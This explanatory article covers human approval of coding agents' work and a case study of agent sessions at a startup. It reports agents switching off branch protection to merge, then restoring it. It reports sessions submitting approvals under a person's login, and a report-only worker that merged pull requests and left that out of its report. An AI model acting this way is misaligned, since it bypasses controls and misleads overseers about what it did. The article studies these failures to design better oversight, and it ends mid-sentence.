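When Anthropic's review agents check a pull request, several of them look for different kinds of bug, and a further step checks their findings against how the code behaves. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Code Review*, a review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average. Reviews are advisory. They end in a "neutral" result that never prevents a merge, and a review that crashes doesn't prevent one either. The company's announcement describes approval as "still a human call".

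A team can use this advice to block merges. Each review ends with a machine-readable count of findings by severity, and the team's own program can block the merge if the count includes any important bugs. This depends on the severity labels, which may be unreliable. In Song's experiment with several models, the other companies' models labelled 70.0% of their correct findings major or critical, but also 54.7% of their false alarms.

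GitHub's Copilot also advises by default, leaving comments that don't count as approvals. Since September 2026, every Copilot review has also included an assessment of whether the change is ready to approve. According to GitHub, that assessment doesn't affect the merge unless an administrator has turned on Copilot's approvals. An administrator can thus move the same reviewer from the first row of the table to the last by changing the settings.

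Cuadron and Gupta's results suggest caution about the last row. In their test, a lenient model with the power to approve would have let through most of the wrong code, while a strict model with the power to block would have held up about half of the correct code, which is annoying but recoverable.

Tests are a better basis for a block. Cuadron and Gupta also gave agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the code left by the last. The agents completed 51% of the chains on their own, and 59% when they got a single "verification failed" message and one attempt at repair after each request that failed a hidden test suite. Naming the failing test helped more than repeating the message. Cuadron and Gupta advise sending the result directly to the agent doing the work, because in a multi-agent system it might otherwise reach only the orchestrator.

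For the reset link, it seems sensible to let the auditor block the plan while a blocking finding is open, let the person overrule the block with a stated reason, and never let the auditor approve the plan. The write gate, rather than the orchestrator, should enforce the block. Abdo and Brom's auditor rated the four unapproved tasks only "serious", one step below blocking, and the orchestrator sent them out anyway, so a missing human approval should stop the work whatever severity the auditor gives it.

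### When agents approve one another

If the gate accepted approvals from agents, the executor could ask to add auth/login.py to its scope, and the auditor could agree. Later the auditor could ask to drop an item from its defect list, and the executor could agree. Each request would have a different requester and approver, so the records would appear to satisfy separation of duties, but the agents would have widened their own permissions without any decision by the accountable person.

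Unlike a human colleague, the auditor faces no consequences for agreeing, and it may know about the request only from what the executor wrote. If the executor wrongly concludes that the person wants the login code changed, its explanation will repeat the mistake, and the auditor will approve the change.

Approvals from several agents also add less assurance than the same number of independent approvals would. In the Claude and GPT-5.4 pairing above, Claude missed 94 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If their misses had been unrelated, both would have missed about 54 errors (94/150 × 86/150 × 150), but both missed 65. Some errors are hard for any model to see, so a second approval adds the least assurance for the changes that most need checking.

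Repeated attempts make approval even less reliable. *What I Learned Building a Correctness-Gated Multi-Agent Workflow for Research* (Miranda, 2026) describes a workflow in which Claude Code, Codex and Gemini each review every pull request and the authoring agent revises it until they pass it. People still make the final decision. Without them, a flawed change would get another chance of approval in every round. Cuadron and Gupta's figures imply that even their strictest reviewer accepted at least a quarter of the wrong code. If a reviewer accepts a particular flaw 27% of the time and the authoring agent never fixes it, the chance that it gets through within three independent rounds is 1 − 0.73³, or about 61%.

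GitHub's settings could produce a version of this problem. In August 2026, GitHub (2026) extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot's own coding agent. Five days later it let Copilot's approvals count. Neither announcement excludes pull requests that Copilot wrote. GitHub doesn't count the approval of the person who asked Copilot for a change, so if a lone developer turns on Copilot's approvals, the only approval that counts may be Copilot's approval of its own work.

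The accountable person could delegate some approvals in advance, such as those for spelling corrections in the documentation. The delegation should name the files it covers and exclude changes under auth/. No agent should be able to approve a change to any agent's permissions. For the reset link, a clean audit means only that the plan is ready for the person to read.

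## How many decisions one person can make

The accountable person has to decide on each audited plan, finished commit and deployment, and agents can submit these much faster than one person can review them. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer who committed a few hundred lines a week before using coding agents and between 10,000 and 20,000 after. At an assumed pace of 400 lines an hour, reading that much code would take 25 to 50 hours a week.

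Small changes also take up the person's time. The reset link needs one new number and two tests, but under Abdo and Brom's workflow the person would approve four documents, and then the commit and the deployment. With the question about old links, that makes seven decisions. A rough formula gives the number of such changes one person can handle:

changes per day = minutes set aside for deciding ÷ (decisions per change × minutes per decision)

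If each change takes seven decisions of five minutes each, a person with four hours a day can handle about seven changes a day (240 ÷ 35). Approving the four documents together leaves four decisions per change and raises the number to 12. Spending only one minute on each of the seven decisions instead raises it to 34, but the approval records would look the same as if the person had read everything carefully.

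Agents also produce decisions that nobody planned. The logs for Abdo and Brom's nine features list 430 problems that agents noticed and left alone, about 1.5 per finished task. In one book, an executor noted in four tasks that the text never referred to two of the figures. The orchestrator copied the note into the log each time, but nobody acted on it until the authors spotted the problem while reading the chapter.

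### What people do when agents keep asking

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. They asked separately about reviewing code and about approving actions, such as running a command or reading a file, because an action can do damage that the diff doesn't show. Of the 105 people who said they carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 64 (61%) also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review.

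Among the 97 people who reviewed code less carefully, 65 (67%) also often approved at least one type of action without close review, which isn't a statistically significant difference from the careful code reviewers. Careful code reviewers were therefore not measurably worse at checking actions, but their care with code did little to predict their care with actions. The survey listed seven types of action, so often approving at least one without close review is a low bar. For any single type, the share who did so ranged from 21% for reading secrets to 36% for using the internet or outside services. Some of those approvals were probably sensible, because a familiar, harmless command needs little thought.

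Among respondents who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. Respondents who gave their agents more autonomy didn't use more safeguards. Half of all respondents said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

The survey relies on volunteers' reports of their own habits, and it can't show what caused what. Wu and colleagues suspect that people review requests less closely as they pile up in a session, but they leave that for others to test. The survey therefore doesn't establish how many decisions a person can safely make per day.

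*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that some Codex users at OpenAI switch off the tool's restrictions altogether to avoid the interruptions. A sizable minority had told Codex to allow every command that begins with the word "python", which permits almost anything, since a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere.

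### Sorting the decisions

The person can save time by making only the decisions that need a person. A program can settle a question if the answer follows from an exact comparison. An auditor can handle a question that requires reading, provided the person sees its report or a mistake would do little harm. The person has to decide when more than one outcome is defensible, when an agent would get wider permissions, or when somebody must answer for a risk.

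| Question in the password-reset change | Who settles it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Is this edit inside the scope declaration? | Program | It compares a path with a list |
| Do the tests pass, and does the commit match the approved digest? | Program | Both have a definite answer |
| Does the plan leave anything undecided? | Auditor | Somebody must read the plan, and the person sees the findings |
| May the executor open a public documentation page from outside the sandbox? | A separate auditor | Little can go wrong, and a refusal costs little |
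| Do old links stop working at once? | Person | Either answer is defensible, and customers live with the result |
| May the task also change auth/login.py? | Person | It widens an agent's permissions |
| Should the finished change merge, and should it go into production? | Person | Somebody has to accept the remaining risk |

The person's time is probably most useful during planning. When Wu and colleagues asked why people interrupted their agents, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, 54% said it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 51% said it had changed more than they asked. Only 34% mentioned a risky command. An early answer about old links prevents the agent from misunderstanding that part of the task, and a program can catch many of the changes nobody asked for.

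For small changes, it also seems reasonable to put the decision record, specification, plan and tasks on one page for a single approval. The person can then no longer correct the specification before the designer plans from it, but redoing the plan for a one-number change takes very little work.

### Auto-review: an agent that answers the executor's requests

Codex's sandbox normally lets an agent read files, edit inside a set folder and run local commands there. Anything else needs the user's approval. In April 2026 OpenAI released Auto-review, which sends those requests to a separate agent instead. The reviewing agent considers what the user asked for, the security policy and the likely effect of the action. OpenAI's *Auto-review* page lists the kinds of action it should block, including sending secrets to untrusted destinations and destroying data. If it refuses a request, it gives a reason,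 and the working agent must find a safer way or stop and ask the user. Auto-review changes who reviews the requests, but the sandbox's limits stay the same.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox, with no review | 9,280 |
| Left the sandbox after the reviewing agent approved | 713 |
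| Refused, and the working agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Refused, and the working agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

With Auto-review, the user faced three requests instead of 720, a 240-fold reduction. Trębacz and colleagues put the usual reduction at about 200-fold and warn that the ratio depends on the work and the sandbox setup.

The saving has to be weighed against the dangerous actions that the reviewing agent lets through. Real traffic contains too few dangerous actions to measure this, so Trębacz and colleagues used test cases, many of them synthetic. The reviewing agent refused 90.3% of the cases in which an overeager agent attempted something harmful, such as an irreversible deletion. It refused 99.3% of the cases in which hidden instructions tried to make the agent run hostile code, leak secrets or upload data. When the test also included deletions and data tampering, the rate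 fell to 90.2%, though Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the additional actions it missed too minor to block. On a third test, it objected to at least one action in 96.1% of harmful runs.

If all seven refusals in the snapshot were justified and the reviewing agent catches 90.3% of dangerous requests, there would have been about 7.8 dangerous requests (7 ÷ 0.903), of which the agent missed about 0.8. At that rate, a person whose agents take 10,000 actions a day would have about five such misses a week. This rough estimate could be too high if some refusals were false alarms, or too low if real cases are harder to spot than synthetic ones.

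The alternative to five misses a week is a person answering 720 requests per 10,000 actions, and the survey gives little reason to expect close attention to each. Trębacz and colleagues don't report how many of the same test cases a person would catch, so it is unclear which arrangement is safer. They report that testers found ways to mislead the reviewing agent, and they warn against treating it as a guarantee of security or as protection against a model that deliberately hides its aims.

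The reviewing agent also never sees the 9,280 actions inside the sandbox. If the executor weakened the 61-minute test in tests/test_reset.py, Auto-review would not check the edit, because the scope declaration allows it, and the person would have to notice it in the diff. Auto-review suits the small requests that come up while the executor works, but the person still has to decide whether to merge.

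### Reusing earlier decisions

A person doesn't need to decide an identical case twice. Bindschaedler and colleagues let their gate reuse an earlier approval if the rules haven't changed, the earlier reviewer's credentials are still valid, and the new case matches the old one exactly. For code, the match covers the repository, the diff and the results of the automated checks, after a program has standardized details such as the order of the files. The gate writes a new record for each reuse that points back to the original decision.

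To see how much work this would save, they replayed the 271,035 past decisions they had collected. They then added two rules that skip review altogether, one for code changes that touch only documentation and one for short translations in low-risk subjects.

| Work | Past decisions | Reviews avoided by reuse alone | Reviews avoided with rules added | Avoided reviews where the person had decided differently |
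|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes | 33,056 | 0.9% | 8.5% | About 1% |
| Translations | 236,532 | 16.8% | 25.0% | About 42% |
| Writing suggestions | 1,447 | 72.0% | 72.0% (no rule) | About 38% |

The last column covers reuse and rules together. The translation rule did especially badly on its own. The translator had decided differently in about 63% of the reviews the rule would have skipped. The rule checked length, structure and agreed vocabulary, but translators also fixed clumsy phrasing and word order. Bindschaedler and colleagues could trace the problem to that rule because each record named the rule behind the decision.

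Reusing approvals would save very little work on code, because the same diff rarely comes up twice. Even with the documentation rule, more than nine in ten changes would still need a fresh decision. The data contained no proof of the reviewers' credentials, so the figures show how often cases repeat but overstate how often a strict gate could reuse an approval. The reset link would still need a fresh decision, because nobody has approved this diff before and the documentation rule excludes changes to authentication.

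The 1% for code measures agreement with people's decisions, which can be wrong. If a reviewer approved every documentation change unread, a rule that approved them all would agree with the reviewer every time. A translator who swaps one good word for another counts as disagreeing, even though the draft was fine. The percentage also counts a misplaced comma the same as a change that locks customers out. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore want each rule to state in advance which changes it covers, what its checks can't detect and how to undo a mistake, however well it has agreed with people in the past.

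OpenAI's figures for Auto-review have the same weakness. The reviewing agent approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. So it seldom blocks requests that users would approve, but some of those users may have approved requests without reading them.

### When an answer could mean two things

The person's answers are sometimes unclear. In one book revision with Abdo and Brom's orchestrator, the person had to decide whether to keep a chapter's original figures or replace them with openly licensed ones. The person replied with a request to redo "the changes related to the author, etc." The orchestrator took this as a yes, although it picked neither option.

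A vague instruction can also waste work without damaging anything. During the same project, the authors told the orchestrator to "carry on with the adjustments and checks". It then had the specification, the plan and the tasks audited six or seven times each within two hours.

The person is most likely to answer vaguely when several projects want attention at once. Asked whether old reset links should keep working, they might type "yes, fix the links", which could support either version of the plan. The harness can prevent this by showing numbered options and accepting only a choice between them:

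```
Question 1 of 1: links sent before the change goes live
  A  They stop working after 1 hour, like new ones
  B  They keep their full 24 hours
Your choice (A or B):
Any other reply returns to the designer as a comment and approves nothing.
```

The approval record can then hold the question, the options and the choice, so later readers don't have to guess what "yes" referred to.

Approvals can also be too broad. While Abdo and Brom were using the workflow to write their own paper, a cloud-sync program changed files twice and the check stopped the work. They told the orchestrator to resume without asking at each step. That was reasonable for sync errors, but an open-ended order also covers problems the person hasn't thought of. For the reset link, a better order would be "ignore changes to file dates until this task ends", which is limited to one kind of change and expires with the task.

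The person may also think of something new while the executor is working, and Abdo and Brom's workflow had no procedure for that. In some features, the orchestrator improvised numbered amendments to the task list, which Abdo and Brom approved, but a direct request in the chat bypassed the amendments.

Their untested remedy, an approved task added during the round, would make the check expect such changes. Suppose that halfway through the reset-link task the person decides the email should mention the new limit. The request could become this:

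```
TASK 2, added during the run: mention the limit in the reset email
  Requested by   the accountable person
  Change         add the sentence "This link works for 1 hour."
  File           templates/reset_email.txt
  Starts         after task 1 ends and the person approves this task
```

The first task's scope declaration doesn't list the file, so the executor would have needed a new approval to edit it anyway. The extra task requires one more decision from the person, but it keeps the requested change from becoming an undeclared one.

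### Should a person still read the code?

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that people should stop reviewing most code changes. It cites research at Microsoft suggesting that reviewers mostly comment on style and small improvements and seldom catch deep logic errors. The paper also argues that agents make matters worse, because a person reading hundreds of lines of plausible code approves it because it looks right and the tests pass, and the review queue still grows. Monperrus proposes that an independent agent review each change and involve people only when it is unsure or the change crosses a set risk threshold.

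Half of the respondents in the Wu survey admitted to approving code they didn't fully understand. InfoQ (2026) reports that 16% of Anthropic's pull requests received substantive review comments before the company adopted its review agents, and 54% did afterwards. *Who Approved This?* (2026) cites a study in which most AI-generated pull requests had no human review.

The paper's proposal to rely on agents' reviews is harder to accept. It offers no new data and describes those reviews as "instantaneous, deterministic, and auditable". Anthropic's reviews take about 20 minutes, and the models Jing tested often gave different answers to the same case. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, models judging finished code did barely better than guessing. To catch missed defects, Monperrus would require several agents to agree, but different models often miss the same errors, as they did in Song's experiment.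 Monperrus also concedes that nobody has a full defence against instructions to approve the code that are hidden in the code itself. If people review badly, that is a good reason to ask them to review fewer changes, but it doesn't show that agents review well.

Gabe Goodhart, an architect at IBM, told the company that he lets agents write most of his code but always makes the git commits himself, to "force myself to take ownership over what I consider 'done.'" For a new project, he agrees on a plan with the agent and then leaves it to work alone. But for a small feature or a bug in existing code, he monitors each change and makes sure the agent has reproduced the fault before it tries a fix.

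People who make the commits themselves don't always read the code first. For new projects, Goodhart commits everything the agent wrote, unedited, and then works through it piece by piece. He also says he finds it harder to keep any one problem in his head with three projects running at once. His account describes one experienced engineer's habits and includes no measurements, but it suggests that having a person make the commits works only if that person still knows what the change is for.

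Anthropic has moved its engineers' attention from the code to its purpose. According to its post *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, the company replaced Git with its own system, Scion, because agents were producing more changes than Git could handle. GitLab's *Scaling Git for the agentic software factory* (2026) reports that daily merges grew from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. At one minute each, approving 30,000 merges would take 500 hours. According to the Anthropic post, as quoted in Second Thoughts' *Anthropic's Scion*, seven people built Scion, a code review tool and half a dozen related systems, and completed the move in five months.

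Claude wrote the code, and Anthropic's engineers still made the overall design decisions. They often had to stop Claude when it broke a central constraint or built something needlessly complicated. According to *1年以内に他社も「もうGitは限界」*, a report from the Japanese technology site @IT, they now review the intent of each change without reading it line by line. Their review tool can distinguish changes that touch only comments from changes to sensitive logic. With thousands of changes merging in parallel, Anthropic relies heavily on automated tests that run after a merge and before deployment, and Claude fixes the resulting conflicts.

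A lone developer could copy the emphasis on intent more easily than the rest. Scion's engineers could rely on unusually thorough tests, including simulations of the whole system, which most small projects lack. A clear intent also doesn't guarantee correct code. For the reset link, "Links should last 1 hour" is clear and sensible, but the code could still start counting from the wrong moment.

In March 2026 Anthropic still left the approval of pull requests to people, but in November it launched Claude Approvals, which can approve them. A team writes a policy file in its repository stating which routine changes Claude may approve and which need human sign-off (Help Net Security, *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review*, 2026). Anthropic advises most customers to begin in an observe-only mode. It also warns that the tool may miss bugs and security flaws, according to ITPro's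 *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*.

On Anthropic's Claude Code team, which uses automated review as one of several checks, merged pull requests more than doubled between June and September, while the share later reverted fell by more than 40%. The lower share is encouraging, but if merges exactly doubled and the share fell by exactly 40%, the team would still have reverted 20% more changes. The models and the team's other checks may also have improved over those months. Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, reports that an agent now lands 65% of the team's product engineering pull requests, and that people still review critical changes by hand.

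Most of the disagreement is therefore about which changes count as routine. Size is a poor guide. A one-line change at Anthropic would have broken authentication, and the engineer behind it said afterwards that they wouldn't have caught it themselves. A list of file paths works better, because a program can apply it and the author of a change can't argue with it. If agents can't approve changes in auth/, the reset link would go to the person, as Monperrus's own exception for high-risk changes would also require. Its diff is short enough for the person to read in full.

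## Proving that a person, not an agent, approved

Suppose the accountable person reads the diff for the reset link and approves it on GitHub, and a year later an auditor asks whether a person really made that decision. For each approval, GitHub records the account, the commit, a state such as "approved" and the time. The record would look the same if an agent had submitted the approval while logged in as the person. The write gate would also let the change through, because the approval would match the commit.

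Adam Manji measured how often this happened at a company where it was routine. *Who Approved This?* covers twelve weeks of work at Bashi AI, a London startup where Manji is the technical lead. Bashi's software helps credit funds analyse borrowers' confidential financial documents. The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, a standard examination of a service company's controls, because clients wanted to know how it protects those documents.

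### Three people, many sessions and one busy account

The engineering team, Manji and two software engineers, merged 786 pull requests between July 21 and October 16, 2026. It planned to show the auditor the rule that a change could enter the main branch or production only if an account other than the author's had approved it and a required test had passed.

Manji ran many Claude Code sessions in parallel. An orchestrator session tracked the work and ran the merges. A project-management session reviewed the engineers' pull requests and relayed approvals. Other sessions each built one feature or handled one data task, and any session could start workers for a single step. All of them used Manji's GitHub login, which could open, approve and merge pull requests and also change the branch protection settings. The engineers' agents used the engineers' logins, so no agent had its own account.

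GitHub's records didn't show whether Manji or a Claude Code session had taken an action, so Manji searched Claude Code's saved transcripts for commands that approved or merged something, then matched each command to an event on GitHub. A hand check of 30 matches found one error, a merge matched to an earlier command that had stopped before it finished. The transcripts begin on September 14 because Claude Code deletes them after about 30 days.

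After the team began working under the approval rule on September 28, and leaving aside a bot that updates outside software packages, Manji's account approved 86 pull requests, and a session submitted every approval. The account also made 317 of the 332 merges. Of those 317, sessions issued the command or ran a merge script for 262 and set up automatic merging for 24. One-off agent scripts merged another 24, and Manji found no command for the remaining seven.

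As Manji intended, the project-management session reviewed an engineer's pull request, confirmed that the tests had passed on the current version and approved it as Manji. Some approvals relayed a decision Manji had made, and others were left to sessions instructed to look hard for faults. Manji kept no record of which were which, so nobody can now tell them apart.

The rule stayed in force without interruption from October 3, and in that time the team merged 263 pull requests into the main branch. For 71 of these (27%), the only approval was one that a session had submitted through Manji's account. In 57 of the 71, the engineer's own commits carried markers left by a coding agent. In those 57, an agent had written at least part of the change and another had submitted the approval, but GitHub showed one colleague approving another's work.

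Manji describes the 71 as approvals for which nobody can establish who decided, not as missing human decisions. The other 192 merges rested on the engineers' approvals, which aren't proven to be human either, because Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' machines.

### A check that anyone can repeat

Manji also tested whether each merge had followed the rule, using GitHub's stored records and ignoring what branch protection was supposed to have enforced. A merge passes if an account other than the author's approved it and the required test passed, both before the merge and both on the exact version merged. As an algorithm:

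```
check_merge(pull request):
    h = the last commit in the pull request

    approved = some review exists where
                 its state is "approved", and nobody dismissed it
                 the reviewer's account is not the author's account
                 it is that reviewer's latest review before the merge
                 it names commit h

    runs = all runs of the required test on h that started before the merge
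    if runs is empty:
        tested = false
    else:
        r = the run that started last
        tested = r succeeded, and r finished before the merge

    return approved and tested
```

The check needs every attempt at the test, but GitHub's API returns only the latest by default. If the check used only the latest attempt, someone could re-run a failed test after the merge, and a later success would hide the failure.

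Suppose the executor opens the pull request for the reset link from its own account. The last commit is 7d2a, and the merge happens at 14:10. The table shows how the check would treat four variations of this scenario.

| What happened | Approved | Tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test passes on 7d2a at 14:02 and the person approves 7d2a at 14:05 | Yes | Yes | Pass |
| The same, but the executor adds commit 91fe at 14:07 and the test passes on it at 14:09 | No | Yes | Fail |
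| The person approves 7d2a at 14:05, but the test runs from 14:09 to 14:12 | Yes | No | Fail |
| The test passes on 7d2a at 14:02 and an agent using the person's account approves 7d2a at 14:05 | Yes | Yes | Pass |

The check catches the extra commit and the late test, but it can't catch the agent's approval because GitHub's data doesn't distinguish the first row from the last.

It is still useful. Branch protection should make every merge into a protected branch pass, so any failure points to a merge that protection didn't cover. The whole study needed about a thousand read-only requests to GitHub, few enough to run the check every night. These are the results for the 723 merges that didn't come from the package bot:

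| Period and destination | Merges | Approval on the merged version | Test passed on the merged version | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setup, to September 27 | 391 | 105 | 379 | 103 |
| Transition, September 28 to October 2 | 59 | 41 | 55 | 41 |
| Enforced, into main | 263 | 263 | 263 | 263 |
| Enforced, into other branches | 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

During setup, the tests nearly always passed before the merge, but 264 merges had no prior approval from another account, and 22 had approval for an older version. Administrators could still merge without approval, so the team hadn't adopted its rule yet, and these failures are less informative than the later ones.

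### How merges got around the gate

Some merges bypassed the approval rule because an agent switched it off. On September 25 one session applied the rule to administrators, and about an hour later another session exempted them again. That second session and its workers merged nine pull requests as administrators, then restored the rule. Four days later a script set the required number of approvals to zero, merged one pull request and put the number back ten seconds later. From September 30, during a security fix that the team had logged as an emergency, scripts turned off enforcement for administrators before each merge and turned it back on afterwards.

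Eighteen of the 59 merges in the transition period failed the check. Fourteen received an approval after the merge and four never did. Every change to the protection settings that Manji found in the transcripts came from an agent session, since the login that could approve a change could also suspend the rule. The transcripts don't include changes made on GitHub's website, so a person may have made others there.

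A misread test result caused another failure. On October 1 enforcement was off, so the merge script was the only safeguard. After a re-run of a failed job, the script checked the pull request's combined status instead of the required test on the latest commit, and it merged four pull requests. Three had failed the test, and the fourth had no test run that began before the merge. The team's change log wrongly recorded all four as passing. The changes may still have been harmless, because the failing test depended on the date and was also failing on the main branch that day. The corrected script checks the named test on the exact commit.

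On October 14 the orchestrator merged seven pull requests in 58 seconds. They were the upper seven in a stack of eight, a chain in which each pull request builds on the branch of the one below and only the lowest goes into main. An engineer had approved all eight, with written comments on each. The orchestrator worked from the top down, and each merge added a commit to the pull request below, so it merged six of the seven on approvals of an older version. Tests on the new versions started 8 to 11 minutes later, and all of them passed.

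Nothing stopped the command because branch protection covered only main and production, and these merges went into working branches. The team had deliberately left those branches out of its rule, so the merges didn't break it. When the combined change of 1,325 lines reached the lowest pull request, GitHub dismissed the old approval, the engineer approved the new version and the test ran before the merge. The design is reasonable, but the records still attribute seven merges in under a minute to the technical lead. They also don't show whether the engineer read the combined change as closely as its parts.

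Conditional approvals left another gap. On October 16 an engineer approved two agent-built pull requests "with one precondition", a fix for a figure that would otherwise have passed as valid. GitHub stored these as ordinary approvals, and both pull requests merged through Manji's account without the fix. If the person wrote "approved, once support staff know about old links" on the reset-link change, the gate would treat it as an unconditional approval. A reviewer with a condition should request changes instead, which GitHub doesn't count as an approval.

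Where protection did apply, it dealt well with pull requests that changed after approval. After September 28, GitHub dismissed 106 approvals because a later commit had changed the pull request. This affected a quarter of the non-bot pull requests, and reviewers approved all but one of those pull requests again before the merge. In 29 of the 106 cases, the new commit only brought the branch up to date with main. One engineer said that approving an unchanged diff again took almost no effort, so in such cases a second approval doesn't show that the reviewer read the diff again.

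### Instructions that nothing enforced

On August 19 Manji's team started a worker for research and explicitly instructed it to report and take no action. The worker merged two pull requests and opened a replacement for a third. Its report didn't mention this, so the team learned of it from a routine query.

The team has since put sessions in separate working copies and protected the main branch, but neither measure limits what a session can do with Manji's login. A session can still merge a pull request that already has an approval, even if its instructions forbid merging.

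Corrections like this one became standing rules in files that later sessions read. The team wrote 45 rules between September 21 and October 8. Software enforced three and partly enforced seven. The other 35 were only instructions, which could affect a later session only if somebody gave it the file. Manji sorted the rules with a model's help and no second person checked the sorting, so the counts may be off by a few, but most of the rules were probably only instructions.

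For the reset link, writing "do not merge" in the executor's task would be the same kind of rule, so the executor has no merge token.

### What an approval meant to the engineers

Manji asked the two engineers what their approvals involved. On a five-point scale, one gave a 3 to the statement that they read and understood every changed line, and the other gave it a 4. The first engineer has review agents read the diff, run the tests and draft the review, then checks the agents' findings and decides what to post. This engineer gave a 2 to the statement that they can tell whether a colleague or an agent prepared a pull request, and the second gave it a 3.

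Both engineers thought review was most useful when it compared the change with something outside the diff. The first engineer found a test that had passed in the automated checks but failed in three of five runs on their own machine. The pull request's author fixed it before the merge.

An approval at Bashi AI could therefore mean that someone read the whole change, that a person checked an agent's findings, or that only an agent judged the change. *Who Approved This?* recommends that a team write down what a person's approval means. In the password-reset project, the rule for auth/ could be that the person approving has read the whole diff, which is feasible for a change of one number and a few tests. The survey is weak evidence because it had only two respondents, and Manji manages both.

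### Who acted and who decided

The same uncertainty affects research on public repositories. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (Chung and Hassan, 2026) reconstructed the history of 29,585 pull requests made with five coding tools, identifying which account made the first commit and which account merged each one. With Copilot, Cursor and Devin, agents started at least 96% of the pull requests. Across all five tools, accounts the study classed as agents merged only 54, or 0.24% of those merged.

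Chung and Hassan traced 54 merges carried out by bots. In 33 of them, a human had reviewed the change before the bot merged it. The other 21 had no recorded review. A person might have set GitHub to merge automatically once the tests passed, or waived the protection rules for that merge, or an agent might have decided alone. Because the logs record who executed a merge but not who decided on it, they treat the 21 as an upper limit on merges that agents authorised by themselves.

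That limit holds only if agents use accounts that are recognisable as theirs. Chung and Hassan count an account as an agent if GitHub labels it a bot or if its name contains a word such as "copilot", "devin" or "claude". Under that rule, the merges that sessions made at Bashi AI would presumably have counted as human, because the sessions used Manji's login. The 0.24% covers only merges by recognisable automation, and nobody knows how many of the merges credited to humans were made by agents using a person's login.

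The data are also old for this field. More than 90% of the pull requests date from the second and third quarters of 2025, well before GitHub let Copilot's own approvals count toward a merge. The logs don't measure how carefully anyone reviewed the code, because, as Chung and Hassan point out, they record the same event for a 30-second "looks good to me" and a thorough review.

They distinguish endorsement, which means that somebody clearly accepted a particular change, from accountability, which means that somebody is responsible for the code once it is in the codebase. A team can be accountable for code that no person endorsed. In the reset-link project, one person answers for everything, so accountability is never in doubt, and an auditor would look for evidence of endorsement.

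### Separate accounts, human owners and a closed channel

Manji proposes several remedies, but Bashi AI had adopted few of them. The right-hand column shows their status three days after the study period ended.

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Position at Bashi AI |
|---|---|---|
| The merge script reads the required test on the exact commit | Failed tests recorded as passing | In use |
| Each agent role has its own account | An agent's approval looks like a person's | Planned |
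| A named person must approve as the code's owner | Approvals from agents could count | Planned |
| Only people can change protection settings | Agents switch off the rule | Planned |
| Somebody other than the last person to push must approve | The pusher approves their own addition | Switched off, planned |
| Review and test rules also cover working branches | Outdated approvals in stacks | Undecided |
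| The merge check runs on a schedule | Nobody notices a bypass | Run once, for the study |

Only the first has a record of working, and a short one. The rest rest on reasoning from what went wrong.

The first step is to give the executor its own account, and Manji cites another project that did so in October 2026 after finding the same problem. This isn't enough on its own, because on GitHub the permission that lets an account open pull requests also lets it submit reviews. The auditor's account could approve the executor's work, and the approval might count, so the rule that counts approvals has to exclude those from agents.

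GitHub can do this with a code-owners file, which lists who is responsible for which files, combined with a setting that requires an owner's approval. For the reset link, one line would do:

```
*    @accountable-person
```

The asterisk covers every file in the repository, including the code-owners file, so an agent couldn't remove the person's name without that person's approval. Agents could still comment and open pull requests, and a program could still merge. Only people could change branch protection.

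Separate accounts also give a more accurate record of who did what when someone works alone. If the executor uses the person's login, the person is the author of the pull request and can't give the required approval. If the executor has its own account, it is the author and the person is the reviewer, but there is still no review by a second person. GitHub doesn't count a user's approval of work that the user asked Copilot to do, and the same reasoning applies to a home-made executor.

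None of this proves that a person approved if the agent can still use the person's login. Manji argues that a decision record which an agent could have written is not independent evidence. The record counts only if it comes through a channel that agents can't use, such as an approval from an account that no agent holds. Adding a session number to each review doesn't help either, because an agent sharing the person's login could type any number.

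In practice this takes more than opening a second account. The person probably reads diffs on the machine where the agents run, and that machine may hold a token or a browser session for the person's account. The person could keep their GitHub login off that machine and approve changes from a phone. This would take perhaps half a minute per change and make it much harder for an agent to use the account. Nobody in these studies has tried it, and it would prove only that someone holding the phone approved the change, not that they had read it.

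It is unclear how much the other settings would have helped Bashi AI. For some of the 71 merges, Manji's account had also made the last push, by bringing the branch up to date. GitHub would have rejected the account's approval of those merges if it treats such an update as a push that needs review, but Manji hasn't tested whether it does. Standards don't yet solve this either, since *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists agent identity among the gaps that standards bodies still have to fill.

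### What a SOC 2 auditor would ask

Auditors judge software changes under criterion CC8.1 of the *Trust Services Criteria* (2020). The AICPA, the American accountants' institute that publishes the criteria, expects an organisation to authorise, design, document, test, approve and implement changes to meet its objectives. It also lists "points of focus" that describe the important characteristics of each criterion. For CC8.1, these include authorising a change before development, testing and approving it before implementation, and having a process for emergencies.

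The reset link fits this order fairly well. The person authorises the work by approving the plan before the executor starts, and the commit is approved after the tests and before the merge. The criterion's wording does not require the approver to be a human or a second person. Manji reads it the same way and says Bashi AI chose to offer approval by another account as evidence.

The institute made the points of focus stricter in 2022 without changing the criteria themselves (Colby, 2023, *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports*). According to Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*, the revision stresses separation of duties, so that no one can approve or test their own work. An auditor who applies this strictly would probably question a one-person project, where the same person requests a change, directs the agents that test it and approves it.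 That person could hire an outside reviewer for sensitive changes or explain to the auditor which other controls make up for the lack of a second person.

*Who Approved This?* matches the questions an auditor would ask with what GitHub can answer. Applied to the reset link, the main ones look like this:

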